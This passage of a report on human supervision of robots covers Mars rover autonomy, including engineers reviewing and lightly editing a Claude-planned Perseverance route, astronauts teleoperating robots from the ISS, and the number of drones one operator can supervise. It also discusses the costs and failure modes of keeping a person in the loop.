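The delay also wastes time after a drive, because scientists would normally have to wait for pictures of the new location, choose a rock and send a command to study it. NASA's AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) software lets the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers make a first choice of rock by themselves.

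Scientists decide beforehand what sort of target they want, such as large pieces of pale bedrock. After the drive, AEGIS takes a picture, looks for the outlines of rocks and measures features such as their size, shape and brightness. It ranks the candidates by the scientists' criteria and points a laser instrument at the best one. The instrument can finish the measurement before anybody on Earth has seen the rock.

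The person still decides the goals but has to express them as a rule before seeing the scene. A geologist might recognise an odd pebble as the most interesting thing in an image, while software set to find pale bedrock would pass over it. This risk is acceptable because a poor choice wastes only one measurement, and the scientists can pick another target the next day. Nobody would want to delegate the choice of a driving route in the same way.

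A newer program, the On Board Planner, also lets the rover do some of its own scheduling. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe how this cuts wasted time and energy. Planners on Earth can't know exactly how long a drive will take, so a fixed timetable has to allow for a slow one. If they reserve an hour and the drive takes 40 minutes, a rover that can reschedule can use the other 20. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain of more than 10% in science productivity since late 2023.

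### A route drawn by Claude

For 28 years, people had drawn the waypoints for every Mars rover. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude did the planners' part of the work on Earth, so the rover itself was no more autonomous than before.

Before Claude could start, JPL's engineers had to give it images from an orbiting camera, data on the slope of the ground, and information gathered over years of driving the rover. Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built the route from ten-metre segments. It then criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

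The engineers checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, examining over 500,000 variables for the rover's predicted position and possible hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, they made only minor changes. Its one example is a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level pictures, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had.

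JPL says the route was planned "without the input of human route planners" and adds that the AI used the same imagery and data they rely on. According to Anthropic, human planners had images that Claude lacked and used them to change the plan. Anthropic's account is less flattering to its own product and is probably more exact on this point.

Review is also most useful for hazards like sand. AutoNav assesses the shape of the ground, so it can miss a smooth patch of soft sand. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Perseverance's slip limit gives it some protection, but it stops the rover only once the wheels are already in the sand, and going around is much better. The engineers foresaw the problem more because they had extra information than because of any special human skill. If Claude had received the ground pictures too, it might have made the same change.

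The drives don't show whether Claude plans better or worse than a person, because nobody tested a human-planned route over the same ground or Claude's route without edits. AutoNav also chose the rover's exact path from moment to moment, as JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows, so it could have corrected for small mistakes in the waypoints. Two successes over 456 metres, about 1% of the rover's total distance by October 2026, are weak evidence of how often such plans would fail. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time, which would be a benefit even if the routes were no better.

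Claude's waypoints don't seem to have become routine in the following months. In August, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, and JPL's October article on the distance record still describes rover planners on Earth choosing the waypoints.

### Moving the person closer

Another way to deal with the delay is to put the operator in orbit around the planet. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the European Space Agency (ESA) have tested this idea from Earth orbit in a series called Surface Avatar. Astronauts on the International Space Station commanded robots in a mock Martian landscape at Oberpfaffenhofen in Germany.

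Experiments before Analog-1 tested force feedback and task commands separately. In KONTUR-2, astronauts used a joystick with force feedback, which pushes back against the hand when the robot touches something. A direct radio link kept the delay low but worked only for the eight to ten minutes when the space station was in range. In SUPVIS Justin, astronauts gave the robot whole tasks instead of steering it. Relay satellites removed the time limit but increased the delay to 0.8 seconds. Analog-1 combined task commands with force feedback over the slower relay link.

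Surface Avatar lets an astronaut use both kinds of control on several robots from one desk. *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin’ Justin* (Bauer, Köpken and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for a wheeled robot with two arms. To give a task command, the astronaut clicks on an object in the camera picture and chooses from a list of actions. The software starts with all the robot's actions for that object, then removes those that make no sense, need too many preparatory steps or involve something too far away.

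A short list saves the astronaut effort, but it can leave out the right action. Johnson and colleagues criticized the third rung of the autonomy ladder for the same reason. Here the astronaut can take over by hand instead, using a joystick to drive the base and turn the head. A second device moves the right arm and lets the astronaut feel the forces on it.

Delay makes force feedback difficult. If the arm touches a rock, the astronaut feels it almost a second later and pushes back too late, and the astronaut and the arm can end up shaking each other. The software prevents this by tracking the energy passing between them and damping the movement when the delay would add energy that neither put in. For driving, the astronaut moves an on-screen virtual robot, which responds at once, and the real robot follows it. The real robot also slows near obstacles, which is a simple form of shared control.

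Only one kind of control can be active at a time. An astronaut who is steering can give a task command at any moment, which ends manual control, but the robot accepts no steering while it is carrying out a task. This makes the handover cleaner and avoids the conflicts over control that occurred with the Birmingham switcher. It also reduces the chance of rescuing a task that is going wrong, because the astronaut can't steer the arm until the robot has finished.

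In the first version, the robot's fingers jumped to match the astronaut's grip as soon as the astronaut took manual control, so an astronaut holding the gripper open could have made the robot drop a sample. Now the fingers stay still until the astronaut's grip matches their position. If the robot is holding something, the hand also stays locked until the astronaut unlocks it.

### What the astronauts achieved

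In July 2023, in the first session with a team of robots, astronaut Frank Rubio unloaded a lander and set down a seismometer, feeling its resistance through the control device. DLR's *Surface Avatar* (2023) reports that he finished all the tasks within the two hours available, mostly without help. Bauer and colleagues also report that astronauts completed all their assigned tasks in six sessions with Rollin' Justin up to 2024.

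Seidel and colleagues give the most detailed figures, from sessions in January and July 2024 in which three astronauts controlled Bert, a small four-legged robot with an arm on its back. All three walked Bert through the landscape and found their targets. The two in July also had to pick up a loose screw with a magnet on the arm. Finding and reaching the screws took about ten minutes, and picking up one took the remaining 15 minutes. The astronauts had only a flat picture, felt no contact with the ground, and had to bring the magnet down almost vertically.

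Preset commands helped with other parts of the task. When an astronaut switched from controlling the arm to making Bert walk, the robot first moved its arm to a balanced position. Once the magnet had caught a screw, Bert stored it automatically. Seidel and colleagues believe these commands reduced mental workload, but they had no NASA-TLX scores or other workload measure to test this. On a seven-point scale, the July astronauts rated the usefulness of an optional second camera view at 6 and interference from poor video at 1.

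All three astronauts succeeded, which is encouraging but makes the results hard to use. Even if the true success rate were only 37%, three successes out of three would happen about one time in 20. There was also no comparison group, because the astronauts chose their own mix of steering and task commands, whereas the Carnegie Mellon team ran the same assembly job in four ways. Nobody knows whether the astronauts would have failed with task commands alone, or how much longer they would have taken with only a joystick.

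### Four robots and a jammed leg

In the final and hardest session, on 24 July 2025, NASA astronaut Jonny Kim worked with four robots: Bert, Rollin' Justin, ESA's Interact rover and a larger four-legged robot called Spot. Kim told Spot to find sample containers and bring them to a transfer station, which it did by itself. Justin then took them to the lander. ESA's *Training robots from space* (2025) describes Justin as guided by a mix of direct control and preset commands, which left Kim freer to think about the overall task than in earlier sessions that required full teleoperation.

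Interact then carried Bert to a cave and set it down. The team on the ground had deliberately caused a fault that jammed one of Bert's legs. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) recounts that Kim had Bert try different ways of walking and rated each until Bert found one that worked on three legs. Kim then steered Bert through the cave with the joystick. The whole programme, including optional tasks, took no more than two and a half hours.

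Kim was able to rescue a robot after a fault because the communication delay was short. Someone had to watch each attempt and respond, so a few dozen attempts that take minutes from orbit could take days with the operator on Earth and the robot on Mars. Kim also chose the goals and decided which robot needed attention, and this part of the job changes least with distance.

The fault was fairly easy to handle, though, because the designers knew which leg would jam and had a tool ready for teaching Bert a new walk. An unforeseen fault, with no tool ready, would test human improvisation much harder. It is also unclear how much the rescue depended on Kim's ratings. In 2024, after the new arm made Bert a quarter heavier, the robot relearned to walk in under half an hour using only its own sensors and computer. If it could do the same with a jammed leg, a person would mainly need to notice the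 fault and start the training, which they could do from much further away.

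## How many drones can one person supervise safely?

Space agencies assign many people to operate one machine. Drone companies want one person to supervise many aircraft, because a delivery service that needs a pilot for every drone in flight will struggle to compete with delivery vans. Police forces, farmers and armies want this for similar reasons.

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep working at an acceptable standard. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulations in which people controlled from one to 12 aircraft, depending partly on how much the aircraft did for themselves. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) calls it impractical to name one number for all drones, because the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the drones'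 behaviour. One can still estimate the limit for a particular job.

### A budget of attention

The usual estimate uses two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore the drone's performance.

Each drone goes through a cycle of NT + IT seconds and takes up IT seconds of the operator's attention in every cycle. The number of drones that fit is therefore

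fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

The 1 is the drone the operator is helping while the others fly alone. If a drone can fly alone for 240 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of help, the estimate is 240/60 + 1, or five drones.

This figure assumes ideal conditions. Five drones at 60 seconds each fill the whole 300-second cycle, so the operator never gets a break, and the drones must need help one after another in perfect order. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each of these drones takes up 20% of the operator's time, so the limit by that standard is three drones, which would keep the operator busy 60% of the time. A fourth would raise that to 80%.

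### Adding the waits

Cummings and Mitchell reach lower estimates by another route, which is to count the time that drones spend waiting for the operator. They distinguish three kinds of wait:

- Interaction: the operator is working on this drone's problem but hasn't yet sent a solution.
- Queue: the operator is busy with another drone.
- Lost awareness: the drone needs help and the operator hasn't noticed.

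They treat the interaction wait as part of IT. The other two make up the waiting time, WT, and the estimate becomes

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of 60 seconds, the five drones in the example become 240/(60 + 60) + 1, or three.

WT in the new formula is better read as a penalty for leaving drones in trouble than as part of a strict time budget. While one drone waits in the queue, the operator is already spending that time on another, so adding the wait to IT counts some time twice. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many drones someone could really control.

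There is also a circularity, because the wait depends on the number of drones. Suppose that the times in the example are only averages, and that both the calls for help and the time needed to deal with them vary at random (following exponential distributions). Standard queueing theory then gives the average wait for each fleet, even if the operator notices every call immediately:

| Drones | Average wait in the queue | Fan-out estimate with that wait |
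|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 s | 3.7 |
| 4 | 48 s | 3.2 |
| 5 | 75 s | 2.8 |

For a fleet of four drones, the estimate of how many one person can supervise is below four. Three is the largest fleet that stays within its estimate, even assuming the operator notices everything.

### Twelve people and four drones

Cummings and Mitchell built a simulation of an attack on air defences to measure the waits. Four drones flew themselves along planned routes to targets that each had a fixed time window. The operator had to change the routes when threats or new targets appeared, and also answered a commander's questions in a chat box.

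Of the twelve participants, nine were officers in training or on active duty and nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated drones professionally. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, so these events came more quickly than they would in a real attack.

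Each person used one of four kinds of decision support:

| Level | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A text table of deadlines and arrival times | The operator |
| Passive | The same information as coloured timelines | The operator |
| Active | The timelines, with warnings of busy periods and advice on moving deadlines | The operator |
| Super-active | The timelines, with a notice before each action | The software, unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

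The interaction wait averaged 81.5 seconds and the queue wait 35.0 seconds. The wait caused by unnoticed problems averaged 263.7 seconds, more than twice the other two combined. For example, an operator might forget to fire at a target and leave the drone circling above it. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quiet sessions and 72% in the busy ones.

Based on these figures, faster controls would probably help only a little. Halving the interaction wait would have saved about 41 seconds, while halving the time taken to notice problems would have saved 132. But the software counted a problem as unnoticed whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, even if the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it. The true time lost to unnoticed problems is therefore probably somewhat lower. The measured time also varied widely between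 people, with a standard deviation of 240 seconds, nearly as large as the mean.

Including the time drones spent waiting lowered the capacity estimates for the busy sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. A person who seemed able to handle six drones would manage about four at best and two at worst. The smallest reduction was at the super-active level, where the software did the most, but even there drones waited because the operator had lost track of them.

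### How good advice overloaded people

In the busy sessions, operators at the active level scored significantly lower than those at every other level, including those who had only a table of text. This seems odd at first, because the active level had the same timelines as the passive level plus some added help.

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, attributes the result to what the software's help encouraged operators to do. The software looked up to 15 minutes ahead for periods when several drones would need the operator at once. It highlighted these periods and suggested requesting a later deadline at one of the targets. Requests made 15 minutes early were almost certain to succeed and last-minute requests were certain to fail, so operators had good reason to plan ahead.

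However, the display highlighted clashes predicted for 15 minutes' time in the same way as those predicted for the next five, although the later ones were much less likely to happen. Under pressure, the operators treated them as equally likely. The software also dealt with each clash separately, so following its advice could create another clash later. Operators kept rearranging the future schedule while drones needed immediate attention. Late in the session, several difficult changes of plan arrived together and long queues formed.

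The time an operator spends reading advice counts toward IT in the fan-out formula. In the earlier example, if each drone also produced one suggestion per cycle and the operator spent 20 seconds on it, IT would rise from 60 to 80 seconds. The ideal fan-out would fall from five to four, unless the advice saved at least as much time as it took.

Only three people worked at each level, so one operator who requested delays unusually often could account for much of the active level's bad result. Cummings and Mitchell caution that the small numbers limit how far the findings apply elsewhere. The mechanism is plausible, and the records of delay requests support it, but comparison groups totalling nine sessions are too small to show that scheduling advice is harmful in general. Advice that faded out the unlikely clashes might have done well.

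Operators in the experiment also coped differently with too many drones. One overloaded operator concentrated on two at a time, missed three targets and let one drone stray slightly into a dangerous area. Another tried to look after all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. By the time this operator sent two drones home, the mission was badly compromised. An interface could make the first strategy easier, for instance with a single button for sending a drone to wait somewhere safe.

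### Consent or exception for several drones

Experiments disagree on which works better: management by consent, where the operator approves every action, or management by exception, where the software acts unless the operator vetoes it. Management by exception seems like it should allow a higher fan-out, because the operator has to step in only when the software is wrong. Under management by consent, each approval adds to the operator's interaction time, and more drones need more approvals.

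Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested manual control, management by consent and management by exception with up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell's summary, management by consent had significant advantages over manual control and produced the best situation awareness and performance, while the results for management by exception were mixed. A 2004 follow-up by Ruff's group found no difference.

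In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report that the management-by-exception level did best on several measures in the MIT simulation, but its drones mistakenly destroyed friendly targets more often. This happened when the commander cancelled a target through the chat box and the operator didn't stop the attack.

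Across all four levels, operators hit seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet ones. Each busy session offered about three chances for such an error, or roughly 36 across the 12 people, so they made it about a fifth of the time. Manual and super-active operators made it more often than passive or active ones, though the difference between levels wasn't statistically significant.

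The super-active operators scored highest on questions about what was happening at that moment, probably because they had more time to look at the screen, but they were no better than the others at predicting what would happen next. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that these operators left the weapons to the software and didn't check each release against the latest orders. If so, they understood the situation fairly well but didn't use what they knew when weapons were released.

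The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict, most importantly that the MIT simulation had no real consent condition. Cummings and Mitchell compare their active level to consent, but its software gave advice about deadlines and the operator fired by hand, whereas under consent the software would propose to fire and wait for approval. The active level's failure is therefore very weak evidence about consent. Comparing consent with veto using the same drones and weapons would settle the matter, but that comparison is missing.

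The studies also automated different work. Ruff and colleagues applied one level of automation to the whole job, from flying to managing the mission. At MIT, the drones always flew themselves, and only the support for managing targets and weapons varied. Management by exception then removed a lot of routine clicking, which is where a veto saves the most effort. It would save less on a task where the automation often made wrong proposals, since the operator would have to study every one.

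Whether a drone should act unless the operator vetoes it (management by exception) or wait for approval (management by consent) should depend in practice on how serious an error would be. Cummings and Mitchell argue that management by exception may be unacceptable for releasing weapons, even if it gives better overall results, and that it suits reconnaissance better. A drone that photographs the wrong ridge loses a few minutes and can go back. One operator could therefore manage the routes of several search drones by exception but require consent before any of them dropped a rescue package near people.

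### One commander, a hundred vehicles

Four drones were too many for some of the MIT operators, yet one person commanded more than a hundred vehicles in the field during DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's commander during the final exercise at a US Army urban training site. The swarm combined multirotor drones and ground rovers.

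In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams compares the commander's job to a quarterback's in American football. The commander picked a prepared play, made small adjustments and started it. The software then had to turn the play into movements for individual vehicles, so the commander didn't steer any of them.

Swarm commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise they also wore sensors, and an algorithm combined five components of workload into one running estimate. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time. The commanders still completed the missions, often in difficult temperatures and wind.

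This is strong evidence that one trained person can deploy such a swarm, but weaker evidence about how safely they can do it. Completing a mission doesn't show how many vehicles the commander lost track of, and no second commander ran the same missions with half the vehicles for comparison. The frequent overload also suggests that the commander had little spare capacity. A few minutes of overload did no great harm in an exercise, but they could matter if something serious went wrong during those minutes.

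The fan-out formula shows how different this is from supervising 100 independent drones. If each drone needed a minute of attention at a time, it would have to operate alone for 99 minutes between turns for one person to supervise all 100. Most small multirotor drones would run out of battery long before then. Suppose the software instead combines the vehicles into five groups, and each group can work for four minutes on a play that takes a minute to choose and adjust. The commander then has five things to supervise, and the number of vehicles in each group hardly affects the calculation.

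That only works when the vehicles are interchangeable. If one of 20 drones watching a building fails, the other 19 can close the gap, and the commander may not need to know. A delivery company can't treat its fleet this way, because each drone carries a different parcel to a different garden, and if one fails over a school, the others can't make up for it. Hardin and Goodrich's simulated search used 200 robots that were interchangeable, like OFFSET's vehicles. No single robot was essential, and robots without orders picked new areas for themselves.

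A swarm also involves more people than its single commander. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation (2023)* describes how a team in the same programme divided the human work into five roles over five large field experiments. The commander set objectives and changed the plan, while the operator commanded the swarm directly, kept track of events and recommended tactics. The other three roles were health engineer, operations officer and field support staff.

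A swarm's size also changes during a mission as batteries run down or vehicles break. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. After an increase of two or four drones, their reported workload was equal to or lower than that of people who had watched that number all along. After a decrease of the same size, it was equal or higher, as if the effort of watching the larger swarm had not fully worn off. This effect on workload disappeared with changes of eight or more drones, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew and improved when it shrank.

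So a supervisor who takes over a colleague's drones should probably receive them a few at a time. But the task was far simpler than a real mission, and software can normally detect a missing drone by itself. Hunt and colleagues point out that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

### Searching the wilderness

When small drones are used for search, fan-out depends less on flying them than on watching their video. Goodrich, Morse and colleagues (2008), in *Supporting Wilderness Search and Rescue Using a Camera-Equipped Mini UAV*, drew on field trials with search and rescue personnel. They treated flying the drone and handling its camera as separate roles, alongside a mission manager and the searchers on the ground. They also found that joining recent video frames into a mosaic, which keeps each patch of ground on the screen for longer, was more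 useful than steadying the picture.

Flying and watching video can be split between different people because their neglect times differ so much. Suppose a drone flies at 12 metres per second and its camera shows 48 metres of ground ahead, so each spot stays on the screen for four seconds. The drone can follow its route for several minutes without help, but a viewer who checks the map for five seconds may miss a person. Live video therefore needs constant attention, which gives its viewer a fan-out of about one, however well the drones fly. Three such drones might need one pilot and three viewers.

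If the drone records video, someone else can also review it later, at their own pace. After the attacks of 2001, firefighters in Florida watched a robot's tape from the World Trade Center and spotted remains that searchers at the site had missed. But a walker lost in freezing weather may not be able to wait an hour while someone reviews the recording.

Automatic detection changes the viewer's job from watching everything to checking what the software has flagged. How far this raises fan-out depends mainly on false alarms. Suppose a drone takes one picture a second for half an hour, 1,800 in all, and each alarm takes 15 seconds to check:

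| Pictures wrongly flagged | False alarms per flight | Time to check them | Drones per viewer, if busy at most 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9 | 2¼ minutes | 9 |
| 2% | 36 | 9 minutes | 2 |
| 10% | 180 | 45 minutes | 0 |

At 10%, one viewer can't keep up with even one drone. The team could make the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more people, and nobody would check the pictures it didn't flag. If the software flags a missing person 80% of the time and the viewer recognises 90% of those, a single pass finds 72%. A second pass would raise this to 92% if the two were independent, but they rarely are, because someone hidden under a fir tree on the first pass is usually still there on the second. Changing the height or camera angle may help more than repeating the same flight.

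In July 2025, such software helped Italian mountain rescuers recover the body of a climber who had disappeared on Monviso, in the Alps, the previous September. Earlier efforts to find the climber had failed. The software analyzed drone photographs of the mountainside and flagged a red patch, which proved to be the climber's helmet. People still had to check the flagged pictures, and one success cannot show how often the software would miss somebody. The case does show the advantage of using software that checks every photograph in the same way, however many there are.

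### What the rules allow

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* (2016) forbids anyone to act as pilot or visual observer for more than one small commercial drone at a time. Companies that want to fly several drones per pilot need a waiver.

In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed replacing much of this with Part 108, a new set of rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs at a certified operator. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. This is close to the supervisor's role on the earlier list. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's expectation that the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous.

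The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a company could not give a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The law firm Pillsbury lists a limit of 100 active drones for a company with a delivery permit, but this limit applies to the company's whole fleet, however many coordinators supervise it.

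Leaving out a fixed ratio is sensible because fan-out varies so much, but safety then depends heavily on the FAA's judgement and the coordinators' training. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL reports that the Pilot Institute, a training company, objected to this, pointing out that dispatchers for crewed aircraft need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training, while the proposal has no comparable test for coordinators. The institute sells courses, so it has a financial interest, but the MIT results give its argument some support. They suggest that the hard part of the job is noticing which drone needs help, and a skilled pilot may not be good at that.

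The rule isn't yet in force, and its limits on coordinators could still differ from those in the proposal. The FAA sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, but its contents were not public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Congress had set a deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed it, and the rule was still under review the next day (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

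The European Union also starts from one drone per pilot. Its rules require an authorisation, based on a risk assessment, for most flights beyond the pilot's sight. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published ready-made assessments for common kinds of flight, and these have generally allowed a remote pilot only one aircraft at a time. A company that wants a pilot to fly more than one has to make its own assessment and convince the national authority.

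The emergency conditions in the American proposal will probably be the hardest part to satisfy. Fan-out estimates assume that drones get into trouble independently, but a storm, a failed phone network or a low-flying helicopter can affect a whole fleet at once. Ryan mentions that a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft will communicate and avoid each other. If a sudden storm means that each of a coordinator's 20 airborne drones needs a minute of attention, the last drone waits 19 minutes, even if the coordinator makes no mistakes and can easily manage the same fleet on a calm day.

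No realistic amount of training would cut that wait to a few seconds. The drones need to be able to land, turn back or get out of the way by themselves, so that the coordinator can attend to the few that can't. A company asking to fly 20 drones per person should therefore have to show what happens when all 20 need help at once, because a trial during a quiet period would reveal little about how the coordinator copes with that.

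## What does keeping a person in the loop cost, and when does it backfire?

A delivery company has to train and pay a drone coordinator even if no drone needs help all day. Rescue teams and space agencies have the same expense with their operators, and they also lose time whenever a robot waits for somebody to work out what has gone wrong. A person who steps in late, in the wrong mode or for no good reason can also spoil a run that the robot would have finished.

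### Getting oriented

An operator who is busy with other work when a robot requests help has to diagnose the problem before fixing it. Sellner and colleagues ran a second experiment on their beam assembly task to find out what the screen should show at that moment. Their software replayed the last few seconds before each request. Thirty-two people watched failed attempts to fit a beam into a connector and had to pick which of seven errors had triggered the request. Between trials they played a video game to simulate having other work.

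The experiment compared four displays:

- the main camera
- the main camera and a computer drawing of the beam and connector
- the main camera and two other cameras
- all of these together

The replay lasted 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or was a still picture. Each person tried four of the 16 combinations, six times each.

People answered fastest after a replay of 5 to 10 seconds, using the main camera with or without the drawing. Response times included the replay, which people had to watch to the end before answering. They still answered sooner with a ten-second replay than with a still picture, so the replay saved them more than ten seconds of thinking. The 20-second replay gave the most accurate answers, but people took significantly longer to respond than with the shorter ones. Its accuracy advantage over the ten-second replay was not statistically significant, so ten seconds looks like a good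 compromise. Extra cameras also made people slower and more accurate. The drawing did not slow them significantly, perhaps because reading one drawing takes less effort than merging several videos.

Accuracy matters more when a wrong diagnosis wastes more time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a longer replay adds 12 seconds and raises the share of correct diagnoses from 70% to 80%. The longer replay saves time on average if a wrong diagnosis wastes more than two minutes, because avoiding a 120-second delay in a tenth of cases saves an average of 12 seconds. Sellner and colleagues timed only the diagnosis and not the repair, so we don't know whether a longer replay would save time overall in their task.

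A replay also covers only the recent past. Ten seconds of video can show that a beam has jammed, but not that the robot has been drifting left all morning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing.

### Training and staffing

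The Carnegie Mellon team tested its own members because novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. That is a lot of training for operators who are still so slow, but a system with three robots and a six-way control knob is an extreme case.

Driving one small robot takes much less practice. In the five-run Birmingham experiment, Chiou and colleagues trained people for 20 to 25 minutes, adding one function at a time. Before starting, everyone had to finish an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision, while coping with sensor noise and the picture task. Over the five runs, average times fell by only about 4%, but times varied much less between people. The standard deviation dropped from 24 seconds to 6 with human initiative, and from 13 to 5 with mixed initiative. A team leader who can't choose who is on shift might value this consistency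 more than the faster average. With ten people in each group, though, one slow beginner could account for much of the initial 24 seconds.

Even on their last run, the trained participants left the robot in autonomy for 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 60% for an experienced experimenter. Their caution was reasonable, since every collision in the experiment happened during teleoperation. Chiou and colleagues suggest training people until their performance levels off, where practical, instead of for a fixed number of minutes. Their participants' performance had not levelled off after 75 minutes, so this advice is hard to follow for a fire brigade whose members may train once and then not touch the robot for a year.

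Staffing is the other large cost, and it can only be cut so far. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad et al., 2016) describes a series of simulator studies with experienced military drone operators. In the first study, five operators each checked the condition of five drones against a paper list. Checking one drone took five minutes, so a fault could go unseen for most of the roughly 25 minutes a full round would take. With moderate automation, an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones efficiently, but could manage the missions and cameras of only three.

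Porat and colleagues then compared one person with a team controlling the same number of machines. The team generally did better, but one person did better when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because a team then had to spend effort on coordination. Passing a drone or a camera to a colleague also causes disorientation, adds workload and makes communication between operators less efficient, so two operators provide less than twice the attention of one.

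### Interruptions and waiting robots

Robots that call whoever is quickest keep interrupting skilled operators, which seems to have happened at Carnegie Mellon, while a less skilled operator may be called only a few times in 15 minutes. Sellner and colleagues suggest letting skilled operators watch and choose when to step in, which gives them more control over their workload. They also think the NASA-TLX questionnaire doesn't capture boredom or frequent interruption very well, so it may understate the burden of being on call.

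Better timing reduced both interruptions and workload in the experiment with the Spot robot, but no comparable measurement exists for an operator on call all night.

While an operator helps one robot, the rest of the team has to know what is going on. At Carnegie Mellon, the other robots watched the work instead of asking the operator. When the operator used the crane to hold a connector still, the camera robot tracked the crane and recognised when it was in place. The robot with the beam then moved in by itself.

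This worked as long as the operator did the expected job, no matter how they did it. If the operator did another job first, or undid earlier work, the team lost its coordination because the software could not work out the new plan. This limitation is awkward because designers want people in the loop largely for their ability to improvise. The solution, which Sellner and colleagues left to future work, is software that infers what the operator is trying to do and then replans from whatever state the operator leaves behind.

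### Modes that nobody has tested

Each choice about who does what adds arrangements for engineers to test. If either a person or a robot can do the acting in each task, and either can do the monitoring, each task has four possible arrangements. A job with ten such tasks has 4¹⁰, or just over a million. Most will be harmless, but engineers can't test them all, and a fault may appear only when control passes at an unlucky moment, as the grip fault did in the first version of Rollin' Justin's hand control.

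The operator can also lose track of which mode the robot is in. Suppose the search robot's operator switches off the safeguard to push through the strip of insulation, then forgets to switch it back on. Ten metres later, the operator steers towards a stairwell for a better look, expecting the robot to stop if it gets too close, but it drives over the edge.

Porat and colleagues cite an experiment by Calhoun and colleagues (2011) in which people using a drone simulator first assigned camera tasks to aircraft and then planned the routes. They did better on both jobs, and on many side tasks, when both jobs had the same level of automation. For anyone applying the four-stage model of automation, this means that choosing the best level for each function separately may not produce the best combination if the operator then has to remember how automated each function is.

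Yet removing modes to prevent confusion may also take away flexibility that operators want. In later work by Calhoun's group, pilots could switch between four kinds of control during a mission, from manual flying to calling prepared plays. The approach looked promising, and the pilots asked for still more flexibility, including several modes within a single task.

### Watching for hours

Supervision is harder than it looks. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The usual remedy is an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings at intervals doesn't solve this either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

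Automation can also hide a fault while it grows. If one of the search robot's tracks starts to drag, the steering software corrects for the pull, and the operator sees a robot driving straight. The operator notices the problem only when the software can't correct any further, which is a bad time to hand over control. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to detect unusual corrections and to fail obviously.

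In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) measured what people do on a long, dull shift. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours, searching for targets, tracking them and destroying the hostile ones. Only one new target became available each hour. The mission's required work took up 1.87% of the session, or about four and a half minutes. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, their phones and a spare screen with internet access.

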